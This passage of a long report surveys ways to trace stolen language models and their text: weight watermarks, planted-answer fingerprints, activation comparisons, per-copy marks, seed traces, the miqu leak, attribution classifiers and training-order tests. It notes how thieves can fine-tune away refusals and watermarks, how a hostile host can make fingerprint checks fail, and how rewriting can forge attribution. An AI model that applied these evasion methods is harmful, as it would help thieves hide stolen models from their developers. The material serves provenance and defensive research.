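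A thief is less likely to merge a stolen closed model with another model. The harshest tests merge the marked model with its unmarked original, and Scharff and colleagues found this to be nearly the worst case for two of the three merging methods they tried. Anyone can get the original of a published Llama model, but a closed model has no public original, and other companies' models usually differ too much in design for their weights to be averaged with it. A thief who had the unmarked version could use it without merging.

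Fine-tuning is the main risk to the watermark. A thief who wants help with a cyberattack may fine-tune the model to stop it refusing, though this isn't necessary for a fake flood appeal, which an ordinary model will write on request. No published test of these watermarks measures the effect of such training. The closest comparison is the instruction tuning by Bakshi and colleagues, which suggests that the watermark would fade most in text similar to the new training examples, and investigators would most want to trace that text. A thief who suspects a watermark may also try to remove it deliberately, and nobody has shown that a weight watermark can withstand every such attempt.

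A weakened mark can still be useful if investigators have several texts from the same source. Suppose they find ten appeals with the same bank details, and the detector flags 29% of texts from the altered model and 1% of other texts. If the errors are independent, the detector would flag at least two of the ten about 83% of the time if the altered model wrote them, and only about 0.4% of the time if it didn't. But false alarms can cluster when every text is tested with the same key, so the false alarm rate could be higher than 0.4%.

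### Whether the results apply to frontier models

Nearly all the durability tests use models with between 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The marked experts are a partial exception, because te Lintelo and colleagues put them into eight models, the largest with 141 billion weights, of which it uses 39 billion for each token. Detection on the unchanged models averaged 92.5% at a 1% false-positive rate, and there was no sign that larger models can't carry a weight watermark. But the paper reports fine-tuning results for only two of the eight models.

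Watermarks could survive better in very large models, because full fine-tuning of such a model takes many expensive machines. A thief may have to settle for a short run or for LoRA, which damaged the watermark much less in the tests on Llama-2-7B.

Larger models may need fewer examples to learn something new, so a short training run could erase more of the mark. Gloaguen and colleagues say it is unclear whether even their encouraging GPT-2 results would carry over to larger models, and that training a mark into a larger model so extensively would be expensive.

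A lab could learn much about how well a watermark would survive in its own model by watermarking a copy, fine-tuning it as a thief might, and running the detector on the kinds of output that most concern the lab. No leading lab appears to have published such a test.

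## Fingerprints that identify a stolen model

A weight watermark lets an investigator test a text without finding the machine that generated it. A fingerprint identifies a model that someone can query or inspect, but it usually can't be used to trace a text found on its own. A partial exception is a test that uses the order of a model's training data.

A fingerprint doesn't help an investigator who has only the flood appeal. But if the fraudster's website also has a chatbot that answers donors, the investigator can send it questions to check whether it is the stolen model. If the police seize the fraudster's server, or the thief posts the files online, the developer can examine the weights directly.

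### Planted questions and answers

A developer can train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a suspicious service later gives the same answer, it is probably running the model.

Instructional Fingerprinting, which Jiashu Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses strings of unrelated tokens as the questions. Ordinary users would never type these strings, so learning the answers barely changes how the model behaves for them. In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) tested the method on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and got the planted answer every time when the models were unaltered. But an operator can easily tell such strings from normal requests.

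The developer plants the question-answer pairs with a short fine-tuning run that makes each answer more probable after its question. Each extra pair can harm the model's other abilities, and with earlier schemes, developers could plant a few hundred at most before the damage became serious. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B with little loss on standard benchmarks.

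Their questions are natural sentences of 16 tokens, which another model writes. A random answer to a sensible question would require a large change to the weights, because its original probability is close to zero. Their method, Perinucleus sampling, looks for an answer that is reasonable but uncommon:

1. The software computes the original model's probabilities for the first token of the answer and sorts them from highest to lowest.
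2. It sets aside the top tokens that together make up 80% of the probability.
3. It picks one of the next three tokens at random.

One of the paper's examples is "What is the official language of Germany?" Suppose the most likely first tokens are "German" (76%), "The" (7%), "Deutsch" (4%), "It" (3%) and "Standard" (1%). "German" and "The" together reach 83%, so the software picks one of the other three. If it picks "Deutsch", the model learns to reply with that word. Across all the fingerprints, the chosen answers had an average probability of 1.4% in the original model.

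Two safeguards limit the damage to the model. After each training step, the software takes a weighted average of the model's weights, 75% original and 25% new. It also mixes text from the original model into the training data.

### How many answers must match

An unrelated model will sometimes give a planted answer by chance. But the software picked each answer at random from three candidates, so even a model that always replied with one of the three would match only a third of the time on average. With *M* questions and *k* candidates for each, the chance that an unrelated model matches more than *m* answers is at most

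exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

Suppose the developer claims a model as its own when more than 60% of the answers match. With ten questions, the formula gives a false-positive rate of up to 24%, which is far too high for an accusation. With 100 questions, the limit is below one in a million, so the developer would still have a strong case even if later training changed almost 40 of the answers. The calculation assumes that the random choices stay secret and that the answers are independent.

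Nasery and colleagues tested persistence by fine-tuning the fingerprinted models on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They then counted how many planted answers were still the model's most likely reply. More answers remained with Perinucleus sampling than with either of two older designs. Alpaca is a small, general collection, so the advantage may not hold after longer or more specialised training.

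The operator of the suspected service can also record the questions used in a check and block them next time. Nasery and colleagues assume the worst case, in which each question works only once. At 100 questions per check, 24,576 questions would be enough for 245 checks.

A developer that gives its weights to several customers can also use many fingerprints to tell the copies apart. It plants a different set in each copy, and a service's answers then show whose copy it is running. Customers could try to defeat this by pooling their copies, and the paper argues that resisting them also takes many fingerprints.

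### False claims of ownership

The formula accounts for coincidence but not fraud. A dishonest company could query a rival's model, note some odd replies and present them as fingerprints it had planted. A thief could also plant new fingerprints in a stolen copy and claim to have developed the model.

Chain & Hash, which Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem proposed in 2024, makes it harder to invent fingerprints after seeing a model's output. The developer writes a list of questions and a list of possible answers, and a hash of the lists determines which answer goes with each question. Anyone can recompute the hash, so a claimant can't choose the answers to fit a model's existing output. With 256 possible answers, the answers to ten questions would all match by chance about once in 10²⁴ attempts.

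A thief could still plant a properly hashed set in the stolen copy. Both sets would then work on that copy, but the thief's would fail on the developer's original. A developer could prepare for such a dispute by giving a third party a dated copy of the hash before deploying the model.

### Hostile hosts

These results assume that whoever runs the model isn't trying to hide its origin. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found that a hostile host could make every check fail for eight of ten published schemes, and 94% and 65% of checks fail for the other two, while still serving users well.

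Instructional Fingerprinting and Perinucleus sampling are among the eight. Three of the researchers helped develop Perinucleus sampling, so they were reporting a weakness in their own work. They urge designers to plan for a hostile host from the start. Failing to find a fingerprint is therefore weak evidence that a service is innocent, but finding one still counts against it.

Some designers have stopped relying on fixed answers. The scheme that held up best, with 35% of its checks still succeeding, trains the model to watermark its answers on a chosen subject or in a chosen language. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* describes the same approach and argues that memorised answers often don't survive fine-tuning or quantization. For example, the developer might train the model to watermark only its answers to French prompts. To check a service, the developer can then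 ask it anything in French and look for the watermark across the whole reply.

Within the chosen subject, this kind of fingerprint also works as a weight watermark. A flood appeal that the model wrote from a French prompt could carry the mark even if investigators had only the text, while an appeal written from an English prompt would not carry it.

EverTracer, which predates the hostile-host result, avoids both odd questions and fixed answers. The developer fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary news texts and trains a separate reference model on 1,000 similar ones. To check a suspect, the software makes slightly reworded versions of each of the 100 texts and compares their probabilities:

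D(x) = ln p(x) − average of ln p(x′)

Here *x* is the planted text and *x′* stands for the reworded versions. A model that has memorised the planted text gives it a much higher probability than the reworded versions, so *D* is large. Subtracting the reference model's value corrects for phrases that are likely under any model. The paper's formula has the difference the other way round, which would give memorised texts the lowest scores, but its rule flags the highest.

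On the same four models, Xu and colleagues recognised 97% to 100% of the planted texts at a 5% false-positive rate. But the check requires the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to a text, and a thief who offers the model as a service has no reason to reveal them. The hostile-host study did not test EverTracer because it covered only schemes that work from a service's replies.

### Traits that nobody planted

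A model can also have identifying traits that its developers never intended as marks. In 2024 a small team released Llama3-V, a model that reads images, as its own work. It turned out to derive from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, whose Chinese developers had used unpublished scans to train it to read characters on ancient bamboo slips. Llama3-V could read those characters too. According to Nasery and colleagues, public scrutiny of this kind led to Llama3-V's withdrawal.

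Few models have such a distinctive skill, but simpler questions can also tell them apart. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 hosted models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, a favourite colour or the result of a coin toss. Models are bad at being random, and for the median prompt and model, the most common answer came up 71% of the time.

Bruckner used ten prompts in four languages and usually collected 30 answers to each. To compare two models, the software calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers to each prompt and averages the results:

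JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

*P* and *Q* are the two models' distributions over answers, and *H* is entropy in bits. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the models have no answer in common. If one model outputs "heads" 90% of the time and another 50%, the divergence on that prompt is about 0.15.

When the test was set so that both kinds of error were equally common, it rejected 7.3% of true matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With only about 120 queries per check, the error rate was 10.6%. Even at the 7.3% rate, an investigator who tested 1,000 unrelated services would get about 73 false matches, so the test can support an existing suspicion but can't establish one by itself. The whole survey cost only $34.44, and it found a flagship model, sold under a proprietary brand, whose answers were indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen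 model.

A stolen copy would probably be harder to recognise than these error rates suggest, because Bruckner's true matches compared two halves of the answers from a single model listing. When different providers claimed to serve the same model, 10 of 34 pairs differed by more than the range for unrelated models. Some providers may have substituted a cheaper model, but differences in how they run the same one could also contribute.

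### Comparing weights and activations

A developer that obtains the suspect files has much better evidence. If the thief has changed nothing, a hash of the file will match the original exactly. If the thief has fine-tuned the model, the developer can treat each set of weights as one long list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity between two models' weights is 1 if the weights are identical or differ only in scale, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that the similarity stays close to 1, but heavy further training lowers it. The comparison only works if both models have the same shape.

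Other methods compare activations, the numbers that a model computes inside its layers as it reads a text. REEF, which Jie Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, runs two models on the same 200 questions and records their activations at one layer. For each model it builds a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of questions. It then compares the two tables, *K* and *L*, with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA):

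CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how closely the values in the two tables vary together. A CKA of 1 means that both models treat the same questions as alike. REEF takes a CKA below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated.

Tang, Wu and colleagues found in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) that many unrelated models score well above 0.5. This is partly because each activation has thousands of numbers, while the test has only 200 questions. Random lists of that length hardly resemble one another, so both tables show each question resembling only itself, which is enough to make the tables look alike. Two sets of random numbers, 8,192 per question, had a CKA of 0.976. A corrected formula reduced it to 0.001.

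The correction did not solve the problem for real models. Seven models with no common ancestor still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another, averaging 0.69. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, which suggests that models learn to organise language in similar ways when trained on similar text. In a test with REEF's settings and the corrected formula, one Qwen3 model scored 0.685 against an older Qwen2.5 model but only 0.674 against its instruction-tuned version. This is a hard case because both families come from Alibaba, but an investigator might well face a similar one.

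Tang and colleagues propose an alternative that tracks activations from layer to layer. It records how much each layer changes them, how that change differs between neighbouring layers, and how far the activations have moved from their starting point. In a comparison of 56 models from seven families, altered versions generally stayed close to their source, while different families followed distinct paths. They also report that the method withstands fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, merging and deliberate attacks. However, the method dates from October 2026 and these results come from its own developers, whose paper is the same kind of evidence that made REEF look reliable.

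The new fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, so a police laboratory or a site like Hugging Face could store one for every major model without holding the models themselves. A match would show only that the suspect file descends from a particular model. That may be weak evidence of theft if the model is open-weight, but a closed model should have no copies outside the machines of its developer and partners.

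### Marks for individual copies

A developer may also want to know which copy leaked. *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes* (Luan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how to give each copy its own mark by reordering the weights without changing what the model computes.

This works because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Many layers have the form

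FFN(h) = Act(hW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where *h* is the input, *W₁* and *W₂* are tables of weights, *b₁* and *b₂* are constants and *Act* is a simple function applied to each intermediate value. Suppose there are three intermediate values, 5, 2 and 7, and the next weights are 1, 4 and 2. The result is 5 + 8 + 14, or 27. If the software puts the values in the order 7, 5, 2 and the weights in the order 2, 1, 4, the result is still 27. Real layers have thousands of intermediate values, so the number of possible orders is enormous.

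The software turns an identifier, such as a customer's name and a date, into a mark in three steps:

1. It converts the identifier into a few numbers.
2. It expands them into a longer list using a Reed–Solomon code, which adds redundancy so that the identifier can survive some errors.
3. It converts each number in the list into a particular order and rearranges one part of the model accordingly.

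Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, has 33 places for such a rearrangement. To read the mark, the developer matches the suspect weights with the original ones, works out how they have moved and decodes the result. The code recovers the identifier as long as

2E + S ≤ n − k

where *k* is the number of values in the identifier, *n* is the length of the expanded list, *E* is the number of wrong values and *S* is the number of unreadable ones. If three values become 33, the identifier can survive 15 wrong values or 30 unreadable ones.

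Luan and colleagues tested the scheme on six models and report that it resists removal and forgery and has minimal effect on performance. A thief who suspects a mark can still try to scramble it. The code should nearly always reveal the tampering, but the developer may not be able to recover the identifier after heavy damage.

A lab that never hands out its weights could still use this method to mark the copies in each data centre or at each cloud partner. The mark would identify where the copy came from but not who took it. It has no effect on the model's answers, so the developer can read it only from the files.

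*EditMark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a per-copy mark that a developer can read by asking the model questions. The questions have many correct answers, such as a request for five whole numbers between 0 and 101. There are about 9 billion ordered ways to choose five different numbers from that range, so one question could in principle carry 33 bits. The software edits the weights so that the model gives the answers that encode its mark.

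A 32-bit mark can distinguish about 4.3 billion copies. Planting one by editing the model took less than 20 seconds, while fine-tuning took an average of 6,875 seconds. The researchers could always read the mark from the edited models. They claim only "a certain degree of robustness" against common attacks, so the scheme suits a developer that distributes many copies and is mainly worried about careless resale.

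### Traces of a model's starting values

Published weights can also contain some of the model's starting values, because not all of them change during training. Before training, software calculates these random-looking numbers from a single number, the seed. In PyTorch, a widely used toolkit, their arrangement also depends on how many processor cores the chip has.

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* used these traces to infer which chips Chinese developers had used. The researcher, Will DePue, searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced the surviving values. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched chips with 148 or 152 cores, which points to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Older models from the same companies matched the previous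 generation, Hopper.

Coincidence is a very unlikely explanation. In a search of that size, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above the average, while the strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that DePue then ran PyTorch on a Blackwell chip and closely reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of starting values from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly. A Hopper chip did not reproduce them. Antipov also notes that nobody had independently confirmed all the findings by mid-November.

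The traces show which kind of chip created the starting values, but the developer could have moved the model to other chips for training. Unemployment Labs therefore treats the match as evidence, not proof, that the model was trained on Blackwell chips. The traces also don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules.

The seed may be more useful than the chip for tracing a theft. DePue found that Kimi K3.1-Pro started from the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be a further-trained version of it. A developer that keeps its seeds could look for the same starting values in a suspect file without searching trillions of combinations. A match would be strong evidence that the file descends from the developer's own model. If a rival had instead distilled the model into newly initialised weights, the starting values would be different, so the test could help distinguish theft from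 distillation. The test would fail if too few of the original values had survived.

### The miqu leak

When a Mistral model leaked in January 2024, people recognised it without any of these tools. A user called Miqu Dev posted the files on Hugging Face around 28 January under the name "miqu-1-70b", and an anonymous user linked to them on 4chan the same day.

VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* describes two early clues to the leaked model's origin. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and one machine-learning scientist wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Neither clue was strong, since anyone can copy a format or invent a name.

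Two days later a user on X compared miqu's answers with those of Mistral-Medium, which Mistral offered only as a hosted service. *Mistral Medium leak confirmed* (Demirkol, 2024) reproduces the post. The user had thought that a prankster might have trained another model on well-known puzzles, but could not believe that a prankster had also made it phrase its Russian answers exactly as Mistral-Medium did. The matching wording was a natural fingerprint, though an informal one with no measured error rate. A model distilled from Mistral-Medium might also have used similar wording.

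On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. He didn't mention Mistral-Medium, so he didn't confirm the user's exact identification.

Mensch also didn't explain what the watermark was or whether it differed between customers. It could have been a pattern in the model's text, a planted answer or a mark in the files. His statement suggests that Mistral knew which customer the files had come from. Mistral could have learned this from a mark unique to each customer's copy or, if few customers had the files, by calling them.

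In Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution* thread, one user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantizing the model. Another replied that the version Mistral gave its partners was already quantized, which fits Mensch's description. There is no public evidence that the watermark helped anyone recognise the model or find the leaker, and it didn't prevent the leak.

The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mistral appeared to have no plans to remove the files from Hugging Face. Mensch only left a comment there, joking that the uploader "might consider attribution".

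### The access each method needs

Anyone could download miqu and inspect its weights, but a thief who keeps the files private may offer only a chatbot, or only finished text.

| Method | Access to the suspect model | What the developer needs | Works on a found text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted answers, including EditMark | Queries | Secret questions and answers | No |
| Watermark on a chosen subject | Queries | Watermark key | Only for text on that subject |
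| Memorised texts (EverTracer) | Queries that return probabilities | Planted texts and reference model | No |
| One-word answers | About 120 queries or more | Trusted copy for comparison | No |
| Cosine similarity | Weights | Original weights | No |
| REEF | Weights, to run the model | Original model or its stored activations | No |
| Computational trajectories | Weights, to run the model | Stored fingerprint | No |
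| Reordered weights | Weights | Original weights and secret code | No |
| Starting values | Weights | Seed, or a search for it | No |

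## Attributing a text that carries no planted mark

A stolen model keeps its characteristic patterns of wording because they come from its weights, and software can learn to recognise them from the text alone. This approach, called passive attribution, would let an investigator study the flood appeal without querying the fraudster's chatbot or seizing a server.

### Learning each model's habits

To build a classifier, researchers send the same prompts to several models, label each answer with the model that wrote it, and train a program to predict the label. Sun, Yin and colleagues did this in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), using 10,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Their classifier named the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing.

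Much of the evidence is in the choice of words. A classifier trained on answers with the punctuation and formatting removed and the words shuffled was still right 88.9% of the time. A much simpler program that counts words and pairs of words reached 85.5%. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The first token of an answer alone gave an accuracy of about 50%.

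The choice of sampler seems to have little effect on a model's text. Sun and colleagues generated text from one Llama model with four common sampling methods and trained classifiers to distinguish each pair of methods. The best classifier was right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A thief who replaces the provider's sampler therefore removes the watermark it adds, but probably leaves most of the traits that identify the model.

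The 97.1% figure depends on knowing that one of five models wrote the text. The classifier gives each candidate a probability, and the probabilities always add up to 100%, so it cannot answer "none of these". It assigns a text from an unlisted model to whichever candidate the text resembles most. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this with a list that included Microsoft's Phi-4 but not Grok. The classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok's texts as ChatGPT's.

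An investigator rarely has a complete list of candidate models, because the flood appeal could come from any of hundreds of public models or from a private one. The developer of a stolen model has an advantage over most investigators because it can generate as many examples of that model's writing as it needs, but it still has to collect examples from all the plausible alternatives and repeat the work as new models come out.

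### Edited text, short text and related models

A fraudster may also edit the text before sending it. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how editing affects attribution among eight models from different families, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They used 799 prompts and a simple classifier, which may help explain why their accuracy on unedited text is below 97%. The table compares a classifier that uses all available clues, including layout, grammar and meaning, with one that uses only words and short strings of letters.

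| Text | All clues | Words and letters only |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 81% | 80% |
| Start and end cropped; formatting, capitals and punctuation removed | 67% | 68% |
| Fully paraphrased by another model | 72% | 68% |
| Paraphrased, then cropped and stripped | 56% | 54% |

After the heaviest editing, the classifier was still more than four times as accurate as guessing, but it was wrong almost half the time with only eight candidates to choose from.

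Sun and colleagues found less damage from rewriting. Their classifier was right 91.4% of the time on paraphrased answers and 91.8% on answers translated into Chinese, but only 58.1% on summaries. However, they trained it on text that the same model had rewritten in the same way, and an investigator seldom knows how a fraudster edited a text. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* that rewriting can also make a classifier attribute a text to a model of the rewriter's choosing.

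The classifier is less accurate on short texts. When Modarres and colleagues cut the most heavily edited answers to 50 words, accuracy fell to about 22% for passages from the beginning or middle and 27% for passages from the end. Social media posts are often even shorter, which makes them harder to trace.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the task. After training on three collections of prompts, the classifier was tested on a fourth, with 40 prompts for each of five kinds of task. It was right for 95% of the answers that argued a case or gave advice and 88% of the creative ones, but only 39% of those that combined given sources and 36% of those that rewrote a given text. A model's habits show less when the prompt supplies most of the content. A flood appeal that the model wrote from scratch would therefore be easier to attribute than one it adapted from a real charity's letter.

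The habits also differ between languages. A classifier trained on English answers correctly attributed 39% of Chinese answers and 35% of Persian ones, so a developer would need examples in every language it wants to investigate.

Related models are harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy ranged from 61% to 72%, where chance is 50%. Sun and colleagues reached 59.8% on four sizes of one Qwen model, where chance is 25%. Distillation had less predictable effects in the tests by Modarres and colleagues. The classifier could tell a distilled Llama model from its teacher 75% of the time, but its accuracy was above 99% for a Mistral pair.

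Modarres and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on mathematics with LoRA and varied the strength of the change. Stronger changes made the altered model easier to tell from the original, though versions with similar strengths often remained hard to tell apart. A thief who fine-tunes a stolen model would likewise make its writing differ more from that of the developer's service. This difference could in principle expose the copy, but the developer has no labelled examples of the thief's version to learn it from.

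### Naming the source without a list

The strongest language models can now try to identify which model wrote a text without any special training. For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected about 75 stories, news articles and opinion pieces from each of 34 models built by 11 labs. They gave five models one text at a time and asked which model had written it. These five models had no list of candidates, no web access and no sample texts for comparison.

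The table gives the share of texts for which each detector named the right lab, model family (such as Claude Opus) and exact model (such as Claude Opus 5.5). The first two results columns split the lab figures by who developed the model that wrote the text.

| Detector | Lab: Anthropic, Google or OpenAI text | Lab: text from the other eight | Lab: all texts | Family | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
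| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

The three strongest detectors recognised text from the three largest labs almost perfectly, and Opus 5.5 did so even for two models released after it. Their explanations cited similar habits. GPT models hedge their claims and leave out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude models put spaces around dashes and end quietly, and Gemini models mix curly and straight quotation marks and invent named sources in news articles. Pasting the text into a program that tidies punctuation would remove some of these clues, such as the mixed quotation marks.

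The detectors were better at identifying the exact model when it had been public for longer. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. For those, it usually named an older model from the same lab. Thieves are most likely to want a lab's newest model, perhaps an unreleased one, and these detectors would at best identify the lab.

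Establishing that AI wrote a text at all is much easier. In the same paper, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written English texts. The error rate may be higher on current writing. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles from November 2026 that a commercial detector had labelled human, though AI may have written some of the flagged articles.

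Desai and colleagues also asked the models to name human authors. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews submitted to a 2020 conference. But the models named the right reviewer only 1% to 4% of the time for public peer reviews that appeared to be AI-generated. Someone who has a stolen model write for them hides most of their own style, so this method would rarely identify them.

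### Models that write like Claude

The three strongest detectors each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and at least 89% of those by Z.AI's GLM-5.3, to Claude. Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6, the two releases before K3.

A detector might attribute a text to Claude because the text resembles Claude's writing, or because it doesn't recognise the text and guesses a lab it knows. Desai and colleagues found evidence of both. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed most texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude but cited few of Claude's traits, which looks like a default guess. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, they cited many more of those traits, including dry wit. A separate statistical comparison of writing styles, which didn't rely on the detectors' judgement, found the same shift toward Claude's style.

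The resemblance is consistent with the accusation by American agencies that Moonshot and Z.AI distilled Claude, but doesn't prove it, because a model could also pick up Claude's style from the many Claude-written texts already on the web. The detectors also attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT.

Sun and colleagues showed that training data can produce such a resemblance. They fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma model on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained two copies of the same Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

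Look-alike models seriously weaken a claim that a text came from stolen weights. Suppose Anthropic lost a model and a detector attributed the flood appeal to Claude. If the detector attributes 98% of the stolen model's texts and 89% of Kimi K3's texts to Claude, this result is only 1.1 times as likely if the stolen model wrote the appeal as if Kimi K3 did. The fraudster may have downloaded Kimi K3, since doing so is legal and much easier than stealing a model. The appeal could also have come from a paying customer of Anthropic, because the official service and a stolen copy produce text in the same style.

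Anthropic could train a classifier to separate its model from Kimi K3. The results for distilled models suggest that this might work well for some pairs of models and poorly for others. The classifier would also cover only the imitators Anthropic knew about, and a criminal group could fine-tune a private imitator on Claude's answers.

### Testing for the order of the training data

Traces of the training process could help show whether a model descends from another or only imitates it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a language model retains text from late in its training slightly better than earlier text. A palimpsest is a parchment on which someone has written over an older, partly erased text.

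Developers normally shuffle the training data, so the order is random. A model trained independently, even on the same documents, should not favour those that came late in the developer's order. If a suspect model does favour them, it probably descends from the developer's model.

When the developer can query the suspect model, the test takes three steps:

1. The developer picks a large random sample of passages from its training data and notes the position, *t_i*, at which each passage *x_i* appeared.
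2. It obtains the probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage.
3. It computes the correlation between the two:

φ = ρ( ln p_suspect(x_i), t_i )

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the passages' ranking by probability agrees with their ranking by position. It runs from −1 to 1 and should be near 0 for an unrelated model. The developer can also subtract the log-probability that an unrelated model assigns to each passage, much as EverTracer corrects with its reference model. In the tests, this cut the number of queries needed about tenfold.

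The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample can make it convincing. With *n* passages, the test statistic is

t = ρ √( (n − 2) / (1 − ρ²) )

A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 passages gives a *t* of 1, which an unrelated model would reach about 16% of the time. Over a million passages, the same correlation gives a *t* of 10 and a p-value below one in a billion billion. If the developer shuffled the data, the p-values are valid whatever the data contain, so setting a threshold doesn't require examples from other models.

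Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. In the three Pythia versions with the weakest evidence, the changes that obscured the model's origin had also made it much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also appears to have exposed a labelling error. A popular Pythia model supposedly trained on a version of the data without duplicates matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

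The method still gave low p-values when the suspect service returned only text and the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from its answers. The developer doesn't have to plant anything, so it can test whether a suspect model descends from one it trained years ago if it kept a record of the order of the training data. However, the test can require many query tokens. It used 100,000 for Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo models, and required 256 million for one OLMo model that had been trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens.

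### Finding the training order in text alone

An investigator who has only the text can't get the model's probabilities for it. Kuditipudi and colleagues offer two versions of the test for this situation. One looks for short strings that the model has memorised. It indexes every run of eight tokens in the training data, counts how many appear in the suspect text, and checks whether the matches come disproportionately from late in training.

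Such matches are rare, so the test needs a lot of text. The researchers put the requirement at several hundred thousand tokens, but their results for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights suggest that it is higher. With 640,000 tokens from the unaltered model, the median p-value was 0.30, which is no evidence. The table gives the median p-values for larger amounts of text and for versions of the model that had continued training.

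| Tokens of text | Unaltered model | After 10% more training | After 43% more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 0.025 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 6.4 million | 0.002 | 0.093 | 0.42 |
| 19.2 million | 0.0003 | 0.044 | 0.29 |

It would take 6,400 flood appeals of 200 tokens each, all from the same model, to reach 1.28 million tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues accept that this version can't trace short posts. They suggest using it to estimate how much of a whole platform's text comes from a particular model.

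Their other version needs far less text but requires retraining. The developer goes back to a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training, reshuffles the remaining data and trains from there again, several times. This produces copies that have learned from the same data in a different order. The software then compares the log-probability of the suspicious text under the original model, *L₀*, with its average under the retrained copies:

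z = (L₀ − mean(L_1, …, L_k)) / sd(L_1, …, L_k)

A high *z* means that the text fits the original order unusually well. For tiny models of 3 million weights trained on simple stories, 320 tokens (the length of a long email) were enough for a p-value below 0.001, with only the last 2% of training repeated.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. The developers of OLMo 2 had already trained three copies of each of two models on different shuffles of the same final data. The researchers used one copy as the suspect and the other two for comparison. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-weight model and 0.001 for the 7-billion-weight model, but a quarter of the trials on the larger model gave p-values above 0.06. Two comparison models are too few to estimate the normal variation reliably, so these p-values are rough.

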